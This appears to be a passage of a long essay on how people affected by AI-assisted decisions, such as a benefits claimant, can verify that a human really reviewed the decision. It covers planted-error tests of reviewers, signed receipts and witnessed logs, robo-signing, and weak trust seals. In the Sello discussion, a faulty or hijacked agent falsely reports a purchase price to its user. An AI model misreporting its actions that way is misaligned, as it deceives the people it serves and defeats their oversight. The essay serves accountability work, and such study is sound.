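The careful reviewer, who catches 80% of such errors, would pass about 99.9% of the time, while the careless one, who catches 10%, would pass fewer than once in 100,000 attempts. Twenty cases are enough to separate these two people, whose override rates were the same over 16,000 cases, but not enough for finer distinctions. A reviewer who catches 16 of the 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%, and one whose true rate is 50% still has a better than even chance of passing.

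A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would find all 20 errors, so the agency should also test the reviewer on 20 cases in which the recommendation is known to be correct, and perhaps allow two mistaken overrides. Someone who decided whether to override each case by tossing a coin would pass the test on errors 59% of the time, but would pass both tests only about once in 8,000 attempts.

These results would give the claimant something she could use. In the office with the careful reviewer, 20 of the 15,920 recommendations that the reviewer approved were wrong, or about one in 800. In the other office, it was 720 of 15,920, or one in 22. She still wouldn't know whether the caseworker had read her letter, but she would have a much better idea of whether to appeal. (To work out these figures, the agency also has to know how often its system is wrong, which planted errors can't measure.)

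### Objections to planted errors

If a realistic test case takes two hours to write, a set of 20 takes 40 hours, plus the time reviewers spend on them. The alternative is to look for the system's real errors and see which ones the reviewer caught. With the good system, only one recommendation in 160 is wrong, so somebody would have to recheck about 3,200 cases to find 20 errors, which would take 1,600 hours at half an hour each. An agency can also give the same test cases to many reviewers, at least until reviewers start warning each other about them.

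A more serious difficulty is that the planted cases may not be realistic. Caseworkers may learn to recognise invented claimants, who tend to have tidy files and no history with the agency. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. A letter that flatly contradicts the recommendation is easy for anyone who reads it to notice, but a real error may consist of an AI system giving slightly too little weight to mental illness in thousands of cases. An agency that wanted good results could plant only obvious errors so that all its reviewers passed.

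The agency could base its test cases on mistakes found on appeal. This would make the cases more realistic, but few people appeal, so these mistakes aren't a fair sample either. It seems better to include several types of error and report the results for each. A reviewer who catches 19 of 20 missing documents but only 3 of 20 misread diagnoses is probably reading the checklist and not the letters. Failing is informative even if all the errors are easy, because a reviewer who misses a flat contradiction is unlikely to notice anything subtler.

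Planted errors could also hurt real people. If the agency planted a false recommendation in a real claimant's case and the caseworker missed it, the claimant could lose her payment. The simplest way to prevent this is to use only fictional claimants. The software also has to stop the resulting letters and keep the test cases out of the agency's statistics and any data used to train the system. The tests would still take time from real claims, more than three hours for twenty cases at ten minutes each. The caseworker might also come to distrust the system and override correct recommendations more often, which is another reason to measure mistaken overrides.

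Much of the testing could happen before any claimant is involved. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to publish evidence that their form of human oversight works. A trial with planted errors would be a reasonable way to produce that evidence. Agencies would still need later tests, because people become less vigilant when errors are rare, and a caseworker in her second year may be much less careful than she was during a two-week trial.

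The remaining objection, from caseworkers, is that secret tests can feel like traps, and that a manager could use the results to discipline people whose real problem is that they have ninety seconds per case. The results are also personal data about the staff. An agency can reduce the unfairness by telling staff that it runs tests but not when, giving each caseworker her results immediately, as the airport software does, and reporting only office-wide figures to managers. Staff who know that any file might be a test may read all of them more carefully, which would help claimants.

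These precautions won't achieve much if the agency rewards speed over careful review. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, used automated income comparisons to send debt notices to people on welfare. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. A caseworker who is tested with a planted error once a month but ranked on speed every week will probably prioritize speed. If most of an office fails the test, the sensible first step is to give people more time per case and test them again.

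## Who can check the record

Suppose the agency tests its caseworkers with planted errors, saves a full decision record for every refusal and publishes excellent results. The claimant still has to take all of it on trust, because the agency wrote the records, holds the signing keys and ran the tests. How much she can check for herself depends on which of four properties she cares about:

| Property | What it means for case 4471 | What can establish it |
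|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the record since someone signed it | A hash and a signature |
| Authenticity | The named party signed it | A signature, plus a reliable source for the public key |
| Completeness | No refusal, approval or override is missing | A second record that the agency doesn't control |
| Truth | The caseworker did what the record states | Evidence from outside the record |

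Cryptography establishes a record's integrity, and also its authenticity once someone trustworthy has vouched for the key. It can expose deletions, which covers part of completeness. It does little to establish truth, because a false statement can carry a valid signature. Designers have therefore tried to improve the evidence by changing who signs.

### When the organisation signs

The simplest arrangement leaves the signing to the organisation under scrutiny or its supplier. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, an individual Internet-Draft that expires in February 2027, describes a small receipt for each request to an AI model:

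1. The organisation's system receives the request and computes its hash.
2. It builds a receipt with the hash, the model's name, the rules it applied, the outcome and the time.
3. It puts the fields in a fixed order and signs them.
4. A verifier, who has obtained the public key by some other route, rebuilds the same text and checks the signature.

The verifier needs to get the key from a source other than the receipt, because a forger could put his own key there. Once she has the key, she can do the rest of the check offline, whereas A-Tag requires an answer from the company's server.

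According to Chueayen, a valid receipt proves only that the holder of the key attested to the fields in it. The signer chooses the timestamp, so the receipt doesn't prove when anyone signed it. It also doesn't prove that the named model ran, that the decision was right or that the organisation issued receipts for all its decisions. If somebody steals the key in 2029, receipts dated 2027 become doubtful too, because the thief can backdate new ones.

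The claimant would learn even less about her caseworker from the receipt. Its outcome field records whether the system let a request through to the AI model or blocked it. For case 4471 it would read "allowed", meaning the AI model was permitted to consider her claim.

### Logs with outside witnesses

An organisation that signs its own receipts can also throw some away. A hash chain makes this harder, but without outside witnesses the organisation could recompute the chain from the beginning to hide the omission.

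Suppose the agency's log has four entries, r₁ to r₄, and r₃ is the approval in case 4471. The agency hashes each entry and then hashes the results in pairs:

h₁₂ = H(H(r₁) ‖ H(r₂))

h₃₄ = H(H(r₃) ‖ H(r₄))

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

This structure is a Merkle tree, and its root depends on every entry. To prove that r₃ is in the log, the agency sends the claimant H(r₄) and h₁₂. She hashes her own copy of r₃, combines that hash with H(r₄) and then with h₁₂, and compares the result with the root. In a log with a million entries, she would need only 20 values.

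On Monday evening, the agency sends the root to several witnesses, perhaps a university, a newspaper and a claimants' charity, and each signs it. Before they sign Tuesday's root, they ask for a short proof that Tuesday's log still starts with all of Monday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. If the agency deleted r₃ overnight, it can't produce this proof. It also can't show one log to the claimant and another to the regulator, as long as both accept only roots the witnesses have signed. The witnesses see only hashes, so they learn nothing about anyone's health.

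If the agency never entered r₃, the witnesses can't help, because, as Zhao proved, an unlogged action leaves no trace in the log. Finding the omission requires a record from outside the log. If a postal contractor billed the agency for 200 refusal letters and the log has 180 approvals, 20 refusals went out without a logged approval. The claimant's refusal letter is also a record from outside the log. If the log has no entry for case 4471, she has found an omission on her own.

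Chrome and Safari deal with omissions by generally rejecting a website's security certificate unless it comes with evidence that public logs have accepted it. A law could similarly provide that a refusal has no effect until the agency has logged it. The agency would then gain nothing by leaving refusals out, though it could still falsely log that a person had approved the decision.

### When the recipient signs

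Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, a preprint, gives the signing to whoever receives an AI agent's request. The man whose agent bought a camera for €590 has good reason to want this, because otherwise the only account of the purchase might come from the agent. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, it would work as follows:

1. The agent carries a signed token that contains the man's public encryption key.
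2. It presents the token to the shop, which checks it and accepts or refuses the order.
3. The shop writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the order and the reply.
4. The shop encrypts the receipt so that only the man can read it, signs it with the shop's own key and sends it to a public log with outside witnesses.
5. The man searches the log for his token's hash, checks the signature and the log's proof, and decrypts the receipt.

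A faulty or hijacked agent can't forge this receipt, because it doesn't have the shop's key. If the agent claims to have ordered the camera for €450, the man can hash that order and see that it doesn't match the receipt. To decide whether a key was still valid, Sello's verifier uses the time when the log accepted the receipt instead of a timestamp chosen by the signer. A thief with the shop's key can't backdate the log's time.

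An agent that contacts no service leaves no receipts, and a shop that colludes with the agent's operator can sign a false receipt. The search may also be incomplete. If the log holds 20 matching receipts and the log's operator returns only ten, those ten will still pass every check. The man could download the whole log or have services send receipts to several logs, but Sello doesn't yet guarantee that he will get every matching receipt.

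Suppose that in case 4471 the agency's AI system sends refusals to a separate payments department, which signs for them. Only the agency could read the receipts, because it owns the AI system, so they would go to the wrong party. Figuera sketches a version that a regulator could also open but hasn't built it. Figuera puts adoption of the existing version at zero in 2026 and explains that services have no reason to issue receipts. Creating a receipt took a laptop less than half a millisecond, so computing power is not the obstacle.

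*Authorization Evidence Chains* (2026), another Internet-Draft, provides slightly more evidence of what the caseworker did. The party that carries out an action signs what it observed, and an optional record shows when the approver was sent the request, viewed it and approved it. The claimant could then learn that the caseworker approved the request two seconds after viewing it.

### When the hardware signs

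A recipient sees only what arrives, so it can't tell which model produced a recommendation. The agency might have told the regulator that it uses model 3.2, which passed an audit, while running a cheaper one. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes having a security chip in the computer sign as well:

1. As the computer starts, the chip stores hashes of the software that loads, including the AI model.
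2. When the system produces an outcome, the software hashes it together with a fresh random number from an independent verifier.
3. The chip signs this hash together with its stored values.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, and compares the stored values with those of the approved software.

Sokolov tested the verifier on four cases. It accepted a correct, fresh signature, reported a mismatch when the model's hash was different, detected a replayed old signature, and rejected a forged outcome. But the chip was simulated in software, and a made-up value stood in for the model's hash. Sokolov acknowledges that the experiment shows that the steps fit together, not that real hardware would withstand an attack. *AIR v1* (2026), a separate draft for hardware-backed receipts, so far covers only two commercial platforms.

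Even a perfect version would only shift trust to the chip's manufacturer and the verifier. It also wouldn't make the human part of the record easier to verify. In Sokolov's scheme, the finding that somebody authorised an action comes from the ordinary software record, which the chip cannot check. The claimant could learn that model 3.2 did recommend refusing her, but she would still have only the agency's word that a caseworker considered the recommendation.

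### When outside institutions sign

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, starts from the way societies already control doctors and judges, who may think what they like but need certain evidence before they act. An AI agent that wanted to prescribe a controlled drug would go through these steps:

1. It declares the prescription to a central hub, which issues a random identifier and lists the facts it needs.
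2. It asks a separate institution for each fact. The hospital confirms the patient's record, a drug database confirms that there is no dangerous interaction, and the licensing authority confirms the prescriber's licence.
3. Each institution signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse the answer for another patient.
4. The hub checks all the signatures and applies a fixed rule. If anything is missing, it refuses.
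5. If the rule allows the prescription, the hub issues it or gives the agent a narrow permission, and logs the decision.

A benefits agency could require the claimant's clinic to confirm what the doctor's letter said, and an independent medical reviewer to confirm that the refusal was consistent with it. That would be much better evidence than the agency's own receipt, because two outside bodies would have to be wrong or dishonest for it to be misleading.

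The signatures still don't make the facts true, as Salfeld-Nebgen concedes. In another of the paper's examples, a rule for releasing new software requires at least two approvals from code reviewers, and the code-review service signs a statement that there were two. The service records how many people pressed "approve" but not whether they read the code. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a more advanced certificate, a mathematical proof that an action satisfies a formal policy, but notes that such a proof doesn't show it was the right policy.

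The four choices of signer compare as follows:

| Signer | What the signature adds | Whom the claimant still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation (Chueayen) | It can't quietly alter what it signed | The organisation, for almost everything |
| The recipient (Figuera) | The agent and its operator can't invent the receipt | The recipient, and the log's operator for a full search |
| The hardware (Sokolov) | The approved model was running | The chip's manufacturer and the verifier |
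| Outside institutions (Salfeld-Nebgen) | The facts come from several independent bodies | Each institution, and whoever wrote the rule |

None of these signers watched the caseworker at work. The caseworker knows best whether she read the doctor's letter, and she could swear to it.

### Robo-signing

In a sworn statement, the signer swears that the contents are true, and the threat of prosecution is supposed to deter her from lying. A notary authenticates the statement by certifying that she appeared, proved her identity and took the oath, but does not check whether the contents are true.

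This failed badly at American mortgage companies. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* uses the term "robo-signing" for having a few people sign large numbers of affidavits and other legal documents for foreclosures. In 23 states, a lender generally had to go to court to foreclose on a home. It could win without a trial by filing an affidavit from an employee with personal knowledge of the loan, and if the homeowner didn't respond, the affidavit was the only evidence the judge saw.

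Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. Cox (2010), the lawyer who questioned him, testified to Congress in *Foreclosed Justice* that Stephan swore that he had custody of the loan records, that he personally knew the facts and that the attached copies were accurate. The notary certified that Stephan had appeared and taken an oath. But Stephan didn't personally know the facts, didn't look at the attachments and hadn't appeared before the notary. He did compare the figures with those on a computer screen, but he didn't know how the figures on the screen had got there.

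Stephan estimated his output at 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and possibly 10,000, according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*. The ABA Journal calculated that 10,000 would leave him 1.5 minutes for each, but at that pace they would take 250 hours. In a month of 170 working hours, he would have had about one minute for each.

The signatures were authentic, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. Cox discovered it by asking Stephan about his job. In the transcript, Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan recognises his signature but doesn't remember signing. His training for the role had lasted three days, and signing documents was his only part in the foreclosure process. A Chase bank employee questioned in another case said she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

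GMAC's parent company halted evictions in 23 states. GMAC said in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* that it had made a procedural error but that the facts in the affidavits were accurate. The facts may have been accurate for many loans, since most of the homeowners had presumably missed payments. But Cox told Congress that only weeks earlier GMAC had certified that it owned a loan that belonged to Freddie Mac, a government-backed mortgage company. He also said that Chase had admitted in New York that it had invented a transfer of one loan, and had then claimed the same kind of transfer in Maine.

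The questioning worked, but late and largely by luck. A Florida court had punished GMAC in 2006 over a similar affidavit, and Stephan had given two depositions before Cox questioned him. According to Federal Reserve testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, mortgage companies' internal audits and self-assessments had also missed specific weaknesses.

Sworn evidence is reliable only to the extent that somebody is likely to question it. Cox estimated that judges rejected more than 75% of these motions when his group or its partner organisation defended the homeowner, though the volunteers may have had stronger cases than average. But fewer than 6% of Maine homeowners who needed a lawyer could get one. If 6 out of 100 had a lawyer and the companies lost three quarters of those cases, the companies would still win about 95 of the 100, assuming judges granted every unopposed motion.

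### Lawyers who certify that they checked

A lawyer or doctor who signs something false also risks losing her licence. American courts have relied on this risk since lawyers began filing documents that cited cases AI systems had invented. In May 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a human had checked the AI's text against a reliable source. Other judges adopted similar rules.

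The main objection is that the certificate is redundant, because a lawyer's signature already certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that she made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, proposed its own AI certificate in late 2023 and dropped it in June 2024. Supporters can reply that a specific question about AI alerts lawyers who don't realise that a chatbot can make up a case. This seems plausible for careless lawyers, but one who is willing to sign a brief without reading it could do the same with the certificate.

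The evidence so far on whether court rules prevent filings with AI-invented material is discouraging but not decisive. By November 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 court cases worldwide involving such material, although many came from people without lawyers, and AI use was also growing. One federal district in Texas has told lawyers since December 2023 to verify AI-generated content, and a year later a judge there fined a lawyer $2,000 for citing cases that didn't exist. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration when AI has generated part of a filing, and in 2025 it caught a lawyer who had relied on invented cases without making one. These examples show that some lawyers break the rules, but finding out whether the rules prevent any such filings would require comparing similar courts with and without them, and there doesn't seem to be a study that does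 this.

Punishment may not be enough either. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that fines and embarrassment were evidently not deterring others.

A false certificate about citations is fairly easy to expose in court, because anyone can look up a cited case in a few minutes and the opposing lawyer has every reason to do so. A benefits caseworker's certificate that she considered all the evidence is harder to check, because the refusal letter doesn't show whether she did.

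### Sealed records of weapon use

An older proposal combines machine records with the power to demand an explanation. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann, two physicists from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, considered how a treaty could ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. A change of software might make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous, and no state would let foreign inspectors read all its code. They therefore proposed verifying that a human controlled each use of force instead of trying to prove that a weapon can't act alone, as Gubrud explains in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014).

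1. An operator selects a target and gives the command to fire. Her console saves what was on her screen, a video that includes her hands on the controls, and codes that identify her and her commander.
2. A recorder on the console, whose design is public, hashes this record and adds the time.
3. The state keeps the record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect only the hashes and times.
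4. The console sends the same hash and time to a second recorder on the weapon, which detects the shot and notes when it happened.
5. If there is good reason to suspect that the weapon acted alone, the organisation can ask the state for the record and check it against the hash.

A command at 14:03:10 followed by a shot at 14:03:12 is in the right sequence. If the weapon fired first, or the shot has no matching hash, the state has to explain why. The second recorder can reveal missing records, which the hash alone can't, because it detects each shot without relying on anyone to report it. But it works only on weapons that the state has registered. A state could also refuse to produce a record, but the hash would prove that the record had existed.

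Gubrud and Altmann admit it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. An operator can lend her key to someone else, and even a genuine video of her hands doesn't show whether she questioned the target the computer suggested. They call their design a conceptual sketch, and a year later Gubrud wrote that it had not received wide recognition.

Much of it would suit a benefits agency. The agency would keep the medical files, the regulator would hold the hashes, and a counter on the machine that prints refusal letters would act as the second recorder.

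### What the claimant could check

Suppose the agency in case 4471 is British and has adopted the best of these arrangements. The claimant can ask on her own for her personal data, which the agency normally has to provide within a month. She can check that the decision record has a valid signature, that it is in the witnessed log, that its timestamp is earlier than her letter and that it contains the letter's hash. These checks establish the record's integrity and authenticity. Her best test of whether the record is true is to compare the caseworker's reasons with the medical evidence she sent. If the agency has only its database row, she can do little more than read it.

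The claimant could find out about the rest of the office through a regulator. The ICO can demand documents and inspect premises, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives it the power to call people to an interview. It could compare the number of letters printed with the number of logged approvals, see how many cases the caseworker approved that morning, and examine the results of any tests with planted errors. The claimant has no right to any of this herself, and she can't make the ICO do it, because the ICO decides how far to investigate each complaint.

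**In court**, the result depends on the type of case. A benefits tribunal looks at her entitlement afresh, so it could award the payment without asking whether a person had read her file. To find out, she would probably need to bring a data protection claim, in which a judge can order the agency to disclose its records and her lawyer can question the caseworker under oath. Judicial review, the usual way to challenge a public body, rarely involves questioning witnesses.

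The caseworker may honestly say that she doesn't remember case 4471. Stephan didn't remember signing his affidavit either, but his account of his ordinary working day exposed the practice. The claimant's lawyer should therefore ask how many refusals the caseworker approves in a day, which documents she usually opens, and what happens when she disagrees with the system.

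## When the proof becomes a badge

Few claimants will ever question a caseworker under oath, and most will see only what the agency prints on the letter. Suppose the agency puts a small seal reading "Reviewed by a person" at the top of every refusal, including the one sent to the claimant in case 4471.

A proof of human review fails if nobody reviewed the case, whereas a badge can stay in place. One way to measure the difference is to compare how often the mark appears in each situation:

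strength = P(mark | a person reviewed the case) / P(mark | nobody did)

The agency puts its seal on every letter, so the probability of seeing the seal is 1 whether or not someone reviewed the case, and the seal's strength is also 1. If caseworkers review half of all cases, the claimant should think it 50% likely that someone reviewed hers, the same as she would without the seal. If the seal appeared on 95% of reviewed cases and 5% of the others, its strength would be 19, and a claimant who received it could be 95% confident that someone had reviewed her case.

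A record that proves one fact can be used as a badge for another. The caseworker's phone tag is good evidence that someone was holding the phone, but it is no evidence that she read the doctor's letter. An agency that prints "Reviewed by a person" whenever the tag is valid is using the tag as a badge for a review it doesn't prove, even if no record was falsified.

### Why marks lose their meaning

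The argument that this tends to happen has four premises:

1. Readers see the mark and not the evidence behind it.
2. The organisation that wants the mark pays the certifier that grants it.
3. Organisations with the most to hide gain the most from the mark.
4. Once a certifier measures something, organisations learn to perform it.
5. Therefore, more and more organisations that don't deserve the mark will get it, and nobody will take it away.

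Each premise is open to an objection. Readers don't have to check the evidence themselves, just as shoppers don't test a butcher's scales, as long as someone with the skill and motive checks it occasionally and readers would hear about a failure.

Edelman (2009) argues in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that if readers learn slowly, a certifier can sell its mark to anyone for a long time before this ruins its reputation and companies stop paying for the mark. The trustworthy companies that join first give the mark its good name, and less trustworthy ones can profit from it for years.

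Organisations with something to hide will seek the mark only if it is easy to get. If an inspector first had to test the caseworkers with planted errors, an agency where nobody reads the files would probably not apply.

A show of human involvement is sometimes as good as real involvement, as when a caseworker reads every letter only because any of them might contain a planted error. Other times it helps nobody, as when writers described by the Reuters Institute deliberately put typos into articles and cover letters to convince readers that a human wrote them.

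The argument therefore seems most plausible where the test is cheap to pass, easy to imitate and unlikely to expose anyone who fails.

### TRUSTe

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. Edelman checked the seal against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site its own email address and counted the messages that followed. The software also installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer and looked for spyware. (Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.) The comparison covered about half a million popular sites, and included a rival seal, BBBOnLine:

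| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so its seal had a strength of about 0.45. On these figures, a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. SiteAdvisor gave one certified site an email address, which then received 485 messages a week.

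TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site that succeeded had to change something first. Both figures are compatible with Edelman's, because a site can improve its privacy policy and still send 485 emails a week. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules set no limit on the volume of email or on what a download might contain, so Edelman was measuring something the seal didn't promise. That is a good defence of TRUSTe's honesty, but it doesn't help visitors who took the seal as a sign of a decent business, as Edelman believes many did.

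The membership also got worse over time, as the slow-learning explanation predicts. By SiteAdvisor's later measurements, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had no data on how the sites behaved in earlier years, so the rise reflects which sites joined and left, not changes in their conduct.

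TRUSTe rarely took a seal away; Edelman cites two revocations in ten years. From January 2003, users sent TRUSTe 3,416 complaints, and it concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet, a company the New York Attorney General later accused of selling the details of 7.2 million users in breach of its own privacy policy.

In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which had told the public that it recertified every company each year. According to the complaint, TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of these recertifications between 2006 and January 2013, while the companies kept their seals. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its process, and the FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. The law firm Winston & Strawn reports that, according to TRUSTe, the missed reviews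 were less than 10% of the total. By that count most seals were up to date, but visitors could not tell which ones were.

BBBOnLine complicates the argument about payment, because it also charged the companies it certified, up to $7,000 a year. It had about three dozen privacy rules, required membership of a local Better Business Bureau, and evaluated applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. The difference in results suggests that how a certifier checks applicants may matter more than who pays it.

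The evidence for BBBOnLine is thin, though. If its members had been no better than other sites, there would still have been about a 7% chance that three or fewer of the 287 failed. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine turned negative, although it was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine was also the stricter scheme, and it didn't last. When Edelman wrote, it had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It then closed its privacy programme to new applicants.

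### A mark that people didn't notice

An extended-validation certificate ties a website to a legally registered company. The company pays a certificate authority extra to confirm its identity, which takes days or weeks, and in return browsers used to show its name beside the web address. The check was meant to stop impostors from getting a certificate in a victim's name. It was much more demanding than TRUSTe's, but in 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll got a certificate for "Stripe, Inc" by registering a company of that name in Kentucky.

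Such a mark protects people only if they notice when it is missing. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) tested whether users notice by hiding the display from 1% of Chrome users for two weeks and comparing them with another 1% who still had it. Each group contained millions of users.

| Behaviour on sites with these certificates | Name displayed | Name hidden |
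|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, relative to page visits | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Suggested card details accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Visits ended by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Site information menu opened | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and accidental clicks on a large label might explain it. One of the 20 most visited sites did get fewer visits from people who couldn't see the name. The researchers also surveyed 1,242 people, showing them a PayPal or HSBC login page. Some versions had the wrong country beside the company's name. At most 8% of any group remarked on it. One of those people wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

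Chrome removed the name from the address bar in September 2019, and Firefox planned to follow in October. The PKI Consortium (2019), which represents the companies that sell certificates, warned of "severe implications" for brand protection. Its members had an obvious interest in the display, but all six researchers worked for Google, which had its own reasons to want the space. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, concedes in its explanation of the change that no single study shows the display to be useless or beyond repair. The experiment also left the web address unchanged, so it can't show whether a missing name would have made people look harder at a suspicious address.

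Even so, the results count against the agency's seal. If people don't notice a missing company name when they are about to type in a password, a claimant is unlikely to notice a missing seal on a letter she receives once. Thompson and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the user when something is wrong, and a Mozilla developer similarly argued for treating security as normal and marking only its absence. A benefits agency could leave reviewed refusals unmarked and print "No person reviewed this decision. You can ask for a person to review it" on the rest. Agencies would be reluctant to print that, so a law would probably have to require it.

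### Labels for human-made books

Publishing has recently produced a whole market in marks of this kind. The News International's *Global push grows for ‘Human-Made’ labels as AI use expand* counted at least eight competing initiatives in March 2026. By that October, according to The Straits Times' *Who wrote your book?*, several were on show at the Frankfurt Book Fair after a series of scandals about undeclared AI use. They check very different things:

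| Label | What the scheme checks | How an AI-written book could still get it |
|---|---|---|
| Icons from sites such as notbyai.fyi | Very little | Someone downloads the icon |
| Human Authored (Authors Guild, US) | The author signs a licence agreement | The author signs a false statement |
| Human creation (Librinova, France) | Detection software, an interview and an auditor's look at the book | The author edits the text until it passes, and prepares for the interview |
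| Books By People (UK) | A declaration, early drafts, research material and analysis of the text | The author also has an AI model write drafts and notes |
| Proudly Human (Australia) | Audits at each stage of publication | The author deceives the auditors repeatedly |

Of the checks with reported counts, the easiest has the most books. About 6,500 titles have the Authors Guild's mark, and about 200 have Librinova's. Books By People had signed up five publishers and, according to Últimas Noticias' *Books by People*, hoped to see its stamp on a first book by the end of the year. The Authors Guild has a large membership to draw on, so its higher count doesn't prove that authors prefer an easy test, but TRUSTe and BBBOnLine show the same pattern.

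The certified party usually pays here too. Authors pay Librinova a small fee, and publishers pay Books By People for membership and again for each book. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that, at launch, Books By People planned to certify publishers as producers of human-authored work. It now reviews individual titles. This narrower claim is better because a publisher with good habits can still receive a manuscript from a dishonest author.

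Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* adds that the UK's Intellectual Property Office has examined and approved its regulations. That approval covers only the scheme's rules, but a reader could easily think the office had also checked how many AI-written books get past the scheme's reviewers. Some projects don't yet have rules to approve. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* (2023) followed one that had promised a catalogue of authors' pledges, and in January 2026 there was still no sign of the catalogue.

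Similar labels can also mean different things. Books By People allows AI for spelling and grammar, while a reader would probably take "AI-free" to rule that out. An author can also sign a false statement in good faith. After Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl*, its author, Mia Ballard, denied using AI herself but said an acquaintance she had hired to edit the book had used it. A caseworker who relies on a colleague's summary of the medical evidence could be in the same position if the colleague had an AI model write it.

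People who run these schemes think the demand for proof is excessive. *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), a post by one of the organisers of a new Canadian label, complains that critics focus on absolute proof and that people use unreliable detectors to shame writers. The complaint is fair, because a false accusation can end a career. But a fallible label can still be useful if its owner can say roughly how often it is wrong, and the owner of a scheme that relies on signatures alone has no way to find out.

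### Humanwashing

An organisation can use the phrase "human in the loop" as a badge, even without a formal seal. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for language that puts an AI system in the best possible light by mentioning a human while leaving out uncomfortable facts about what that human does. Such language can be true, since a caseworker who presses "approve" every two seconds is, in some sense, in the loop.

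Wilson and colleagues trace the phrase "in the loop" to remotely controlled machines, where a robot's sensors sent information to an operator and the operator sent instructions back. A benefits system has no such loop, because an application goes in and a letter comes out. In ordinary speech, keeping someone "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. A company can therefore use the phrase to suggest that a person has control when she may have only information.

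They advise anyone who comes across the phrase to ask whether the human helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions, what effect she has, and what evidence there is of it. If she has no evident effect on decisions, they consider the phrase likely to be humanwashing. This test seems right for an office as a whole but, like the EDPS's definition of meaningful oversight, it is hard to apply to a single case.

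### The moral crumple zone

Humanwashing also gives people somebody to blame when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human with limited control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

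One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. It showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The light was a badge in the sense used here, because it looked the same whether or not the valve had closed. The operators then reduced the emergency cooling, and much of the early blame fell on them.

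The human in a crumple zone, who takes the blame when an automated system fails, is sometimes partly at fault. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety operator was looking at her phone. American accident investigators faulted both her and Uber's poor safety culture. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had failed at her job, but it required her to stay alert for hours when she rarely had to intervene.

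Signed approvals could make this problem worse. Today, if case 4471 turns out to be a mistake, the caseworker can point out that a script or a colleague could have created the database row. She couldn't say that if the approval came with a fingerprint, a phone tag and an independent timestamp. The record would show her name, the time and the exact refusal, but not the target of two hundred cases a day or who put the doctor's letter two menus away. An inquiry that worked from these receipts would hold individual caseworkers responsible, and never their managers.

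As one remedy, a manager could add a second signature to the receipt, confirming the conditions under which the caseworker gave her approval, including how many cases she had that day and whether she had the power to award the payment. The receipt would then help protect the caseworker, in addition to identifying her.

The agency could also give the caseworker a truthful alternative to "approve", such as "processed without full review". If "approve" is the only button, a caseworker with ninety seconds has to choose between signing something misleading and falling behind. An agency may dislike the second button because refusals recorded with it would probably count as solely automated under Article 22, but that description would be accurate.

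### The case for certification

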